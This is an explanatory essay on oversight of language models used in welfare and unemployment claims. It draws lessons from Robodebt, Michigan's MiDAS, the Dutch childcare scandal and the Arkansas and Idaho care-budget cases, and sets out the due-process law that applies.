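# Oversight of language models that handle citizens' claims against the state

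## Claims, complaints and the places where language models enter

States decide who gets unemployment pay, food assistance, disability support and asylum by ruling on claims. A claim is a request that the state grant, continue or restore something the law may entitle a person to. An official called an adjudicator decides the claim and issues a determination, which the person can challenge. A grievance is a complaint about how a public body acted or failed to act, and a person can bring one whether or not there has been a determination. The number of claims is very large. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2020 between 23.6 million and 45.4 million Americans drew unemployment benefits, depending on whether one counts from census or tax records, and nearly 40 million received food assistance.

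Public bodies now use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, at several points in this work. A model may answer a claimant's question, summarize a file or draft a letter. When it comes between a person and the official or rule that decides the claim, it is an intermediary, and its mistakes can change the outcome even if a human signs every decision. Oversight means catching and undoing those mistakes, and what it requires depends on the stage of the claim at which the model is used.

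### One claim from enquiry to appeal

Dana Whitlock, an invented claimant, worked nights in an American care home and quit after the home cut the night shift to one person. Unemployment insurance is for people who lose work through no fault of their own, so someone who quits must show they had a reason the law accepts.

A person who has quit her job first asks whether she can claim unemployment benefits at all. She may telephone the agency, read its website or ask its chatbot. No file exists yet and no official has decided anything, but a wrong answer can stop her from applying. Ho and colleagues cite federal survey figures for 2022 in which only a quarter of unemployed people applied for benefits, and most of the others did not think they were eligible.

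Dana applies anyway. She reports her earnings and explains how and why she left. The agency notifies the care home, which replies that she walked out without giving a reason. To check whether Dana earned enough in the qualifying period, the agency mostly does arithmetic on wage records that employers file. But deciding whether she left through no fault of her own requires discretion, the room the law leaves an official to judge the individual case.

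Because the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator begins fact-finding by sending both sides questions about whether Dana reported the staffing problem, to whom, and what the manager did about it. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built and tested a drafting tool with Colorado's labour department, which they describe in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. They watched adjudicators there search personal spreadsheets of stock questions, paste one into the case system and edit it to fit. Each round of questions has to wait for replies, so fact-finding can take weeks. It also protects the claimant. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Unemployment Insurance* (2022) that the Department of Labor reads federal law as giving claimants a right to notice of any eligibility problem and a chance to answer it before a denial.

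The agency then makes its determination and sends a notice, the letter that gives the outcome, the reasons and the deadline for a challenge. If Dana loses, the agency may look at its decision again, which is called reconsideration. Britain requires this step for most benefits before a claimant can go to a tribunal. On appeal, an administrative law judge holds a hearing. If Dana wins, the care home can appeal too.

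Now suppose that nine weeks pass with no determination and nobody answers the phone. Dana has nothing to appeal, so she can only file a grievance with the agency's complaints unit, an ombudsman or her state legislator. At most, this can get her an apology or pressure on the agency to process her claim. Claimants have learned that contacting elected officials speeds things up, as The Century Foundation's *States Still Challenged in Making Timely Unemployment Payments to Laid Off Workers* observes, though enough such contacts add to the agency's workload and lengthen the wait. The same event can also justify both a grievance and an appeal. If the agency loses a document that Dana sent, she can complain about the loss and cite the missing evidence as a ground of appeal. Whoever sorts the incoming post has to tell appeals from grievances, because an appeal put in the complaints queue may miss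 its deadline.

### What a language model does, and how it goes wrong

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word fragment is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set the model's billions of internal numbers by training it on huge collections of writing, and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Nothing in this procedure requires checking each sentence against Dana's file or the state's statute, so a false sentence comes out in the same assured, grammatical prose as a true one.

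According to Ho and colleagues, the chatbot that New York City launched for businesses in October 2023 wrongly told landlords that they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers and that they could not evict tenants who refused to pay rent. Newer models make fewer such errors, and developers can also reduce them by having the program fetch official pages and answer from those. Readers still cannot tell from the wording which answers are wrong. A relevant fact missing from otherwise plausible text is even harder to spot, because nothing on the page looks suspicious.

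Older kinds of program fail differently from language models. A fixed-rule program applies conditions that a programmer wrote in advance. The same entries always give the same result, an auditor can trace that result to a line of code, and a wrong rule causes errors in every case it applies to. Many of the chatbots that American states launched in 2020 were of this type, with a menu of topics and prepackaged answers. A risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a case based on how past cases turned out. It comes without reasons, and its typical error is to cast suspicion on a legitimate case. California stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a vendor's fraud-detection system had flagged; Ho and colleagues report that more than half proved legitimate. A language model may give different answers to the same question on two occasions. It will also supply reasons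 for any answer, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

### Five roles

As an adviser, a model answers questions from the public before or during a claim. Britain's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat on Anthropic's Claude to answer from about 100,000 government web pages. *GOV.UK Chat rolls out in beta as GDS plans agentic AI deployments*, a trade-press article in Biometric Update, reports that after two pilots in 2025 the service planned a release in the GOV.UK app in early 2026. Users get links to the pages behind each answer and a reminder to check it. Estonia's government chatbots still use older keyword-based software, which is clumsier in conversation but less likely to mislead. An adviser's mistakes are hard to oversee because they may leave no trace in any claim file. If Dana had asked a chatbot, been told "no" and given up, there would be no notice and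 no determination for a judge to overturn.

An intake and sorting clerk receives applications or complaints, asks for missing details and sends each submission to an office. India's government uses a chatbot to receive citizens' complaints. In Dana's case, the danger is that the appeal could be sent to the wrong office.

A summariser condenses an interview or file for the adjudicator, as a Home Office tool does with asylum interviews in Britain. If the summary of Dana's file leaves out an email in which she warned her manager about the staffing, the adjudicator may deny a good claim for lack of evidence that the agency already holds.

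A drafter writes questions for fact-finding or reasons for a determination. In the Colorado system, one model proposed topics from the claim papers, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among them, and a second model turned the chosen topics into questions for the adjudicator to edit. The system was tested on past cases in a closed computing environment, not in live use, and showed no average gain over adjudicators who worked unaided in the same trial.

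A decider settles the claim without an official judging it first. Ho and colleagues describe AI help with adjudication as newly emerging among American states, and they quote one agency's claim that its system "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog in a month. The agency's own account does not establish that a language model made any determinations. Ukraine's Diia.AI, an assistant in beta when Biometric Update described it, issues income certificates to users who request them in the chat. But copying out an official record requires little judgment, while Dana's claim depends on it. Whether a system drafts or decides also depends on how people use it. If an adjudicator signs drafts without reading them, then regardless of the official procedure, the system has made the decision.

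### How well officials do without a model

A model's error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often officials err at the same task. Magesh and colleagues state that 44% of American food-assistance denials are incorrect, and that the share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52% during the pandemic. Both figures trace back to government statistics, but the 44% is misleading.

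The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* covers cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food benefit. A case counts as an error if the decision was wrong, the notice was unclear or late, or the state mishandled a procedural step. In fiscal year 2023, 44.5% of cases had at least one of these faults, but the decision itself was wrong in 17%, or about one in six.

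The procedural faults still matter for oversight because they leave households with a right to challenge the decision but no good way to use it. Notices were inaccurate in 18% of cases and unclear in 15%, and the state sent no notice in 7%.

The combined rate was already 34% in 2019, up from 23% in 2016, so the pandemic cannot account for all of the increase. For fiscal year 2024, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a national rate of 43.81%, with South Dakota at 7.07% and Georgia at 82.30%. The national average is therefore a poor benchmark for a tool in either state. This measure is different from the payment error rate, which adds overpayments and underpayments together and was 10.62% for fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026).

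The fall in timely unemployment payments is better supported. States report monthly how long first payments take, and the Department of Labor publishes the data in *First Payments Time Lapse (ETA-9050)* (2021). Ho and colleagues, using the department's data, describe a drop in the share paid on time from roughly 90% to nearly 50%. NECN, also using the department's figures, reported in 2021 that about 7% of recipients had waited more than three weeks in January 2020 and about half in June 2020. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that at least 6.2 million workers waited a month or more for pandemic-related benefits.

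However, June 2020 was the low point of a crisis. In the six states that GAO examined, new claims that spring were about 10 to almost 25 times as high as a year earlier. More ordinary times make a fairer baseline. *Building Resilience* (2025) gives national figures for such times, and Rock's *‘Worse Than I’ve Ever Seen’* (2025) and the North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *Division of Employment Security First Unemployment Benefit Payment Follow-Up* give state figures. The Department of Labor expects 87%.

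| Place and period | First payments on time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States, January 2020 | about 93% | NECN |
| United States, June 2020 | about 50% | NECN |
| United States, fiscal year 2022 | 61.2% | *Building Resilience* |
| United States, fiscal year 2023 | 69.1% | *Building Resilience* |
| New York, first half of 2025 | 64% | Rock |
| North Carolina, July 2024 to November 2025 | 72% | North Carolina Office of the State Auditor |

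The rows are only roughly comparable, because the federal score allows some states 14 days and others 21, while NECN used 21 throughout. All of them count first payments, so they leave out people whom the agency wrongly turned down or who are still waiting.

A separate federal check covers the quality of unemployment decisions. Each quarter the department samples 60 to 100 determinations per state and scores each out of 100, deducting points for thin fact-finding, misapplied law and poor written reasons. A determination needs 95 points to pass, and 75% of a state's sample should pass. Ho and colleagues calculate that states met that mark only 52% of the time between 2010 and 2019, and that New Jersey, Florida and Pennsylvania met it less than 5% of the time.

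Administration without language models is often slow and quite often wrong, so a model does not have to be perfect to improve on it. But the comparison has to use the same measures for staff and model. An agency that counts only wrong outcomes against its model, while quoting 44% for its staff, makes the model look better than it is. So does an agency that measures only speed, and Magesh and colleagues noticed that vendors' demonstrations during their project focused almost exclusively on speed. A language model may also be unable to fix some of the delay, which The Century Foundation blames on identity checks against organised fraud, the loss of experienced staff and decades-old computer systems.

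### Contestability, audit and human review

Contestability is a person's practical ability to find out about, challenge and reverse a decision or the material behind it. It includes a right of appeal, but that right is little use to someone who was never notified of the decision. Human review is examination by a person who has the authority, information and time to change the outcome, so a signature from someone who lacks any of these does not count. Audit is systematic checking of a sample of cases, or of the whole system, against a stated standard.

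In the earlier example, the case summary omits Dana's email to her manager. Only human review can catch that error before it affects her. The adjudicator can open the file, find the email and decide how much weight to give it, but an adjudicator who reads only the summary has no reason to look for it. Review can also fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own knowledge or the file contradicts it.

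Dana knows that she sent the email, but nobody inside the agency knows this at first. A challenge lets her tell them and add evidence that was never in the file. To make one, she needs a notice that gives the actual reason for the denial, and preferably a copy of the summary. Contestability does not help people who never challenge anything, such as the enquirer who gave up after a chatbot's wrong answer. It also rarely corrects errors in the claimant's favour, since few people appeal against being paid too much.

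An audit that compares a few hundred summaries with their files can show how often the model drops evidence, and for which kinds of claimant. Neither Dana nor her adjudicator could learn that from one case. An audit can also cover uncontested denials and wrongful grants. It usually comes too late to help the people in the sample, and someone has to act on its findings. In 2022 American states filed 874 corrective action plans after failing to meet federal unemployment standards, and many of Washington State's were a few sentences long. The only stronger sanction is to withdraw all of a state's administrative funding, which, as far as Ho and colleagues can tell, the federal government has never done.

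## How earlier automated welfare systems failed and how they were corrected

Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands, Arkansas and Idaho all allowed appeals when their automated systems began taking benefits from people entitled to them. Most of the systems still ran for years. None used a language model, but courts and inquiries have since examined the internal documents, so we can see in some detail which checks failed and why.

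### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security benefits. By law, benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so that people got help in the fortnights when they earned little. But the tax office's figures from employers covered longer periods, often a whole year. According to the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement with victims, a program spread this pay evenly over the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and treated any excess as undeclared income (Murphy, 2021, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*).

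Leah Brennan, an invented claimant, packs fruit for the first half of the 2011–12 financial year. She earns $1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. When the season ends, she has no work for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no income and draws unemployment benefit. Her employer gives the tax office one figure, $15,600, and lists the whole year as the period of employment. The program divides $15,600 by 26 and gets $600 a fortnight.

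The income test then turns this phantom $600 into a debt. Klapdor, in *Raising the allowance income free area*, a parliamentary briefing, gives the rates. The first $62 a fortnight was free, each dollar from $62 to $250 cut the benefit by 50 cents, and each dollar above $250 cut it by 60 cents. For Leah that makes

0.50 × (250 − 62) + 0.60 × (600 − 250) = 94 + 210 = $304 a fortnight.

Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, the false overpayment comes to $3,952. The scheme's 10% penalty brings the demand to $4,347.20, although Leah owes nothing. The calculation would be right for somebody who earned a steady $600 and hid it, but many people on benefits have irregular work. The assumption of steady earnings fitted students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

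Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Officers averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. This history comes from the overview of a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to the recipient. Recipients got a letter asking them to explain the mismatch online, and if they did not answer or could not produce enough documents, the averaged figures stood.

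A recipient might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letter to push people online. Many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would be raised against people who had not responded. Responding was also risky, because some people confirmed their annual total, which was correct, without being warned that the program would then average it. By late January 2017 the online system had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

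Legal advice was the first of several safeguards that existed on paper. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and said that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. It was part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had the draft finalised.

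A person who received a debt notice could also ask for a review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some people won there. Murphy counts about 29 tribunal decisions up to 30 May 2017 that rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The department did as the tribunal directed in each case but kept averaging other people's income. It did not appeal the decisions, although an appeal could have led to a court ruling on whether the whole scheme was lawful. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so a claimant would have had trouble learning that others had already won on the same point.

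The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017 after newspapers published many accounts of wrong debts. When the Ombudsman asked about the 2014 legal advice, officials replied that the department had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns, which was untrue. The Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system* (2017) criticised the system's usability and transparency and the department's service. But it accepted that the rules in the software matched the law, and ministers quoted it for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

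Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff preparing the Cabinet proposal. It called both acts serious corrupt conduct and cleared the four other people whom the royal commission had referred.

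Two court cases ended the scheme. In the first, early in 2019, the department recalculated the claimant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded that September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings. The government conceded the second case in November 2019, four years and four months after the scheme started and about five years after the first internal warning.

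By then the government had claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis, and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It cancelled the debts, refunded the money and in November 2020 agreed to pay another $112 million to settle a class action. Murphy, who approved the settlement in June 2021, saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive "stuff-up" was more likely. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, which supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 another Federal Court judge set aside Murphy's approval and approved up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million for compensation (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).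 Most eligible people can take a fixed $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had already made a similar mistake. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with employers'. Employers reported wages quarterly, while claimants reported them weekly. According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the software spread the quarter's wages over its weeks, so a claimant who had honestly reported no pay for a week appeared to have lied.

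MiDAS went further than Robodebt because it accused people of fraud, which requires intent. It sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended, and recorded a finding of fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. Michigan then charged a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. Magesh and colleagues mention fines as high as $100,000.

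Claimants had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. But notice of the fraud finding could go to the same neglected account. Many people first heard of the finding when the state took their tax refund, long after the deadline. Legal aid clinics noticed the pattern among their clients, and a federal lawsuit followed in 2015. That year, roughly two years after the launch, the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings and began to review the old ones.

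The reported number of people wrongly accused varies because writers use figures from different stages of that review. Magesh and colleagues give more than 20,000, which matches the first batch. Other writers give 40,000 or more.

| Wrong findings | Findings reviewed | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| about 21,000 (93%) | 22,427 | First batch, all made by the software alone |
| about 34,000 (85%) | 40,195 | Completed review in 2017, findings made by the software alone |
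| about 44,000 (70%) | 62,784 | Completed review in 2017, including findings in which staff took some part |

All three rows count findings, and one person could have more than one. Staff took part in 22,589 findings, and about 44% of those were wrong. That is far lower than the 85% for findings made without staff, though the cases that reached staff may have differed from the rest. An error rate of 44% is still unacceptable for accusations of fraud.

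Michigan refunded about $21 million, but its victims waited much longer to learn whether they could also claim damages. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action begun in 2015, the state first argued that the claimants had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the time limit ran from the day the agency took the money, not the day it sent the notice. In July 2022 the court held that the state could owe damages for taking people's property without a fair procedure, and three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million.

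### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax administration's interpretation of the law caused ruinous debts for parents. The administration pays working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, parents pay the rest, and the two sides settle up afterwards. For years it held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit. If a year of childcare cost €13,000, the state advanced €12,000, and a mother could prove she had paid only €800 of the remaining €1,000, the administration would demand the full €12,000 back because of the missing €200.

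From 2013 the administration used a statistical model to score applications for risk and help staff choose whom to check. One of its inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Fraud teams also worked without the model. In 2014 they stopped payments to some 300 families because they suspected the childminding agency those families used, before establishing that any of the families had done anything wrong.

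Parents had to prove their innocence with contracts, invoices and bank statements, and often could not find out which document was missing. They could object and then go to court, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, had endorsed the all-or-nothing reading and kept to it until October 2019. An appeal could therefore follow the proper procedure and still confirm the error. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the 300 families in 2017 and recommended compensation. An internal legal adviser had reached much the same view in a memo that March, but senior managers did not act on it.

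A lawyer for some of the parents, two journalists and a handful of members of parliament pressed the government until it gave way. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020, six years after the 300 families lost their payments. It blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the next month. The state has recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims, and each receives at least €30,000. Deciding who qualifies has taken years because it means reopening old files one by one.

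### Care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

The two American home-care cases concerned how much help people received, not accusations or debts. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for help at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. In Arkansas, a nurse used to assess each person and recommend a number of hours. From January 2016, the nurse entered answers to a long questionnaire, an algorithm assigned the person to a tier, and the tier determined the hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost hours of help a day although their condition had not improved.

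Claimants could ask for a hearing, but once the tier fixed their hours, a hearing officer had little to weigh when they argued that they needed more help. Neither the claimants nor the officials who defended the cuts could explain how particular answers led to a particular tier. The vendor's software had failed to account for diabetes and had miscoded cerebral palsy, but these errors emerged only in litigation.

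In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the system because the department had not properly told the public that it was replacing nurses' judgment with an algorithm. A permanent order followed in May 2018, more than two years after the change. Neither order depended on showing that the algorithm gave wrong answers, which would have been much harder for the claimants than showing that the notice was inadequate.

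Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In 2011 many budgets fell sharply. When people asked why, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Those affected sued in January 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and obtained the formula through the court. The state had built it from past records, after discarding about two-thirds of them as incomplete or unreliable. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, and the state later agreed to build a new one. In both states the main remedy was to stop or replace the method, which could not make up for the care people had already missed.

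### How much of this was the software's fault

Programming errors caused some of the harm. Besides the errors in Arkansas, Robodebt's online platform sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and counted wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name, according to the overview in Tasmanian Times. But fixing these faults would not have removed Leah's false debt, which came from the averaging that the department had asked for. Michigan's software also worked as its designers intended when it treated a failure to reply as fraud. The Dutch rule would have ruined families even if clerks had applied it by hand. Idaho is harder to classify because its formula may have been arithmetically correct, but the officials who relied on it had thrown away most of the data.

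Money was the priority in at least two of the cases. Robodebt's designers needed hundreds of thousands of debts to reach the savings in the budget, and the Dutch fraud teams had to recover enough to pay for themselves. Under that pressure, officials see a lawyer's warning as an obstacle. Carney, a law professor and former member of the Australian tribunal, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better but do little about these deeper causes. These cases seem to support him. An audit of the code would have caught the diabetes error, and perhaps the averaging if the auditor had also read the Social Security Act, but it would not have made anyone act on the findings.

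Automation still mattered a great deal because it increased the volume, in Australia from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week. It also removed the officer who might have looked at Leah's file and telephoned the orchard. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's view that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Michigan's 44% is a reason not to overstate the effect of that removal, since a member of staff who starts from the machine's accusation and has no time to investigate will let many false accusations through.

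### What carries over to language models

An agency in a hurry is enough to cause most of these failures, and they could recur in much the same form around a language model. An agency can still treat silence as agreement, send notices to inactive accounts, and concede the appeals it would lose while carrying on as before. To address these practices, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, plain-language notice that a decision is automated, publication of significant tribunal decisions, and a body with power to audit automated systems. These measures apply to a generative system as well as to an averaging program. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle.

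Robodebt made the same mistake every time, so the Federal Court could define an invalid debt by a few conditions. The main ones were that the department had relied only on tax office data, had averaged it, and had no other evidence of steady earnings. The government could then search its own records for debts that met the conditions, including those of people who had never complained. The lawyers needed until mid-2020 to see that the class contained several different groups, and the accounting firm KPMG had to verify the sorting, but the job was finite. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) makes the general point that an algorithm which decides thousands of cases identically leaves a pattern that outsiders can check if they can get the evidence. In the 168 legal cases Stewart collected, people usually lacked that evidence.

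Suppose an agency has a language model summarise 433,000 files, and the model leaves something important out of 3% of them. Both the scenario and the rate are invented. About 13,000 people are affected, but the omissions differ. One summary omits an email to a manager, another a doctor's letter, and a third the date someone moved house, so no search of the records will pick them out. To be sure of finding everyone affected, somebody would have to compare all 433,000 summaries with the files. Auditing a few hundred would be enough to estimate the error rate, but not to identify all the people affected.

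Language models also make errors that repeat. If an agency's instructions to the model misstate a rule, or the model relies on an outdated web page, the same mistake may affect many of the cases that involve that rule, and the agency can trace those cases much as Australia traced its debts. Scattered errors also have an advantage because no single mistake reaches everybody. A model that drops evidence from 3% of files does less harm than a rule that is wrong for every seasonal worker in the country.

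Scattered errors are also much harder to notice from outside. Robodebt became a scandal in the summer of 2016–17 because thousands of people had received the same kind of letter and could compare them. Thirteen thousand people who are each affected by a different omission have no shared story to take to a newspaper, and each may conclude that an official simply disbelieved them. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that systems which route, condense and draft paperwork can keep failures inside an organisation, so that fewer become public. He finds that countries with more capable and more digital administrations have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after controlling for the growth of their AI industries. This is consistent with his argument, but better administrations may also make fewer mistakes, and records of public incidents cannot separate the two explanations.

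The royal commission also wanted agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. This would have been enough to expose the fault in Robodebt, since anyone with the averaging rule and the income test could have worked out Leah's $3,952. Publishing a language model's instructions is useful, but an expert cannot tell from them which files the model misread. For that, the expert needs the summary the adjudicator saw and the file as it stood that day. An agency that has not kept both cannot reconstruct them by running the model again, because the new summary may leave out something else.

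## What the law requires when a machine helps decide a claim

Most of the law that binds a benefits office using a language model is older than the model. Courts worked out what officials owe claimants when clerks and caseworkers did the summarizing and drafting. Everyone agrees that these duties apply to the final determination, but people disagree about whether a summary or recommendation the adjudicator read beforehand is also part of the decision. The answer affects whether Dana Whitlock can see the summary that left out her email, and whether the omission makes her denial unlawful.

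### The duties that came before AI

A hearing depends on notice, because Dana cannot answer the care home's account until someone tells her what it is. Reasons come after the decision and make an appeal possible. In Britain, benefits regulations entitle claimants to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. An agency that cannot explain why it stopped a payment breaches that duty even if it was right to stop it.

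The person who decides must also be impartial, which rules out anyone with a stake in the result and usually anyone reviewing their own earlier decision. A model has no salary or career at stake, but the rule against reviewing one's own decision is still a useful guide. If a model recommended stopping a payment, the agency would be unwise to have the same model summarize the file for the appeal.

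Two further rules protect discretion. When a legislature gives a power to a particular official, that official cannot hand it to somebody else without legal authority. Doing so is called unlawful delegation. Officials may follow a general policy, but they must stay willing to depart from it when a claimant presents something it does not account for. An official who refuses to do so fetters her discretion. An adjudicator who lets a model settle cases has therefore delegated her power, while one who reads each file but has decided in advance to always follow the model's recommendation has fettered her discretion.

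English judges also examine how an official reached a decision. The official must consider everything relevant, ignore anything irrelevant and make reasonable inquiries. The duty to inquire is called the *Tameside* duty, after a 1976 case about schools. A court can also find a decision unlawful if it rests on an important mistake of fact that made the process unfair. These rules are important for summaries written by a language model because a claimant can rely on them without proving that a machine decided anything.

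### Goldberg, Mathews and two invented tools

In the United States the equivalent duties come largely from the Constitution's due process clause. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York welfare recipients whose payments the city could stop before any oral hearing. The Supreme Court held that before payments stop, recipients must get notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to question adverse witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who relies only on the law and the evidence at the hearing. The Court thought it unsafe to rely on a caseworker to pass on the recipient's side, as the city had proposed, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against the recipient.

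Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* limited this protection. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without a prior oral hearing, and the Court held that he was not entitled to one. Disability benefits were not based on financial need, eligibility depended mostly on doctors' reports, and he could reply in writing before the payments stopped. The agency also gave recipients a summary of the evidence it considered most relevant and let their representatives see the file. The claimant could therefore check the summary, which an asylum applicant in Britain cannot do today.

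Courts now decide how much procedure is due by weighing three factors from *Mathews*:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Suppose a state buys a tool that drafts routine letters, such as acknowledgements and requests for payslips. Most of these letters take nothing from anybody, so the private interest is small and a quick check by staff will usually do. But a request for payslips may carry a deadline after which the agency closes the claim, and a draft with the wrong date can cost someone a month's income. Ordinary software can insert the date and a clerk can confirm it at little expense, so the second and third factors both favour requiring this safeguard.

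Suppose the state buys a tool that reads files and recommends stopping payments. In one month it makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 400 are wrong. Officials catch 100 of those, so 300 people lose money they are owed. If the agency sent each person the recommendation and the reasons before stopping payment, with time to reply, perhaps 200 of the 300 could correct the mistake. The private interest may be money for rent or food, and repayment after a successful appeal will not undo an eviction. The state would pay for the letters and for some extra weeks of benefit to people who were not entitled to it. For a payment that people live on, *Goldberg* strongly supports notice and a hearing before the payment stops.

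Although courts do not multiply these numbers together, an agency that has never measured them has little evidence to offer on the second factor. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that adopting an untested AI system probably violates due process. They add that under *Mathews* a judge considers one claimant's circumstances, while a change to a model can affect every claimant at once. Their argument is persuasive as a reading of the test, though they acknowledge that the leading cases on modernised benefit systems have not imposed a general duty to test.

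The closest case is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which concerned care budgets in Idaho. In 2015 a federal appeals court found the state's notices inadequate because they did not properly explain why a person's budget had fallen. In 2016 the trial judge ruled on the formula itself, which was unreliable and created a high risk of wrongly taking away care that people were entitled to, and people could hardly challenge a calculation nobody had explained to them. Under the second ruling, an agency must use a reliable method even if it explains its decisions clearly and allows appeals. A language model has no formula to inspect, so evidence of its reliability has to come mainly from tests on real files.

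Keeping the old system can also be unlawful. In *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), a federal court in Missouri heard a case against a food-assistance agency that had too few staff to give applicants the interviews they needed. Applicants then lost benefits for missing those interviews. Ho and colleagues report that the court ordered monitoring of the agency's progress in answering calls and offering interviews. An agency can fairly count shorter waits as a benefit of a model if it also counts the model's errors.

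*Goldberg* and *Mathews* were about people already receiving benefits, whereas Dana is applying. Her protection is firmer than that difference suggests, because the Social Security Act requires states to offer anyone whose unemployment claim they deny a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal.

### Is a summary part of the decision?

Courts have long allowed officials to rely on other people's summaries. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court said that subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence, but the officer who decided had to consider it. In *Jeffs v New Zealand Dairy Production and Marketing Board* (1966), the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, set aside the board's decision because the board had adopted a committee's recommendations without learning what the witnesses had said. It added that an accurate summary might have been enough in some circumstances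 if it adequately disclosed the evidence and arguments. On this view, Dana's adjudicator may use a summary. But if the adjudicator denies her claim for lack of evidence that she warned her manager, a summary that omits her email is probably inadequate.

The best-developed argument about language models concerns two Home Office tools. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises interview transcripts, and a companion tool answers questions about conditions in applicants' home countries. The argument appears in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, an opinion by three barristers dated 22 February 2026 and commissioned by Open Rights Group, a digital rights group. It is advocacy by experienced lawyers, and no court has ruled on it.

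The barristers object to an official relying on the summary instead of the original material when deciding an asylum claim. If the summary leaves out something important, the official has failed to consider it, even if the model processed the full transcript. The decision could also rest on a mistake of fact, a real possibility given that 9% of summaries in the pilot were inaccurate or lacked required information. The barristers accept that no problem arises if the official properly considers all the original material. They do not claim that the tools decide cases, and from what they know of current practice, they see neither delegation nor fettering of the official's discretion.

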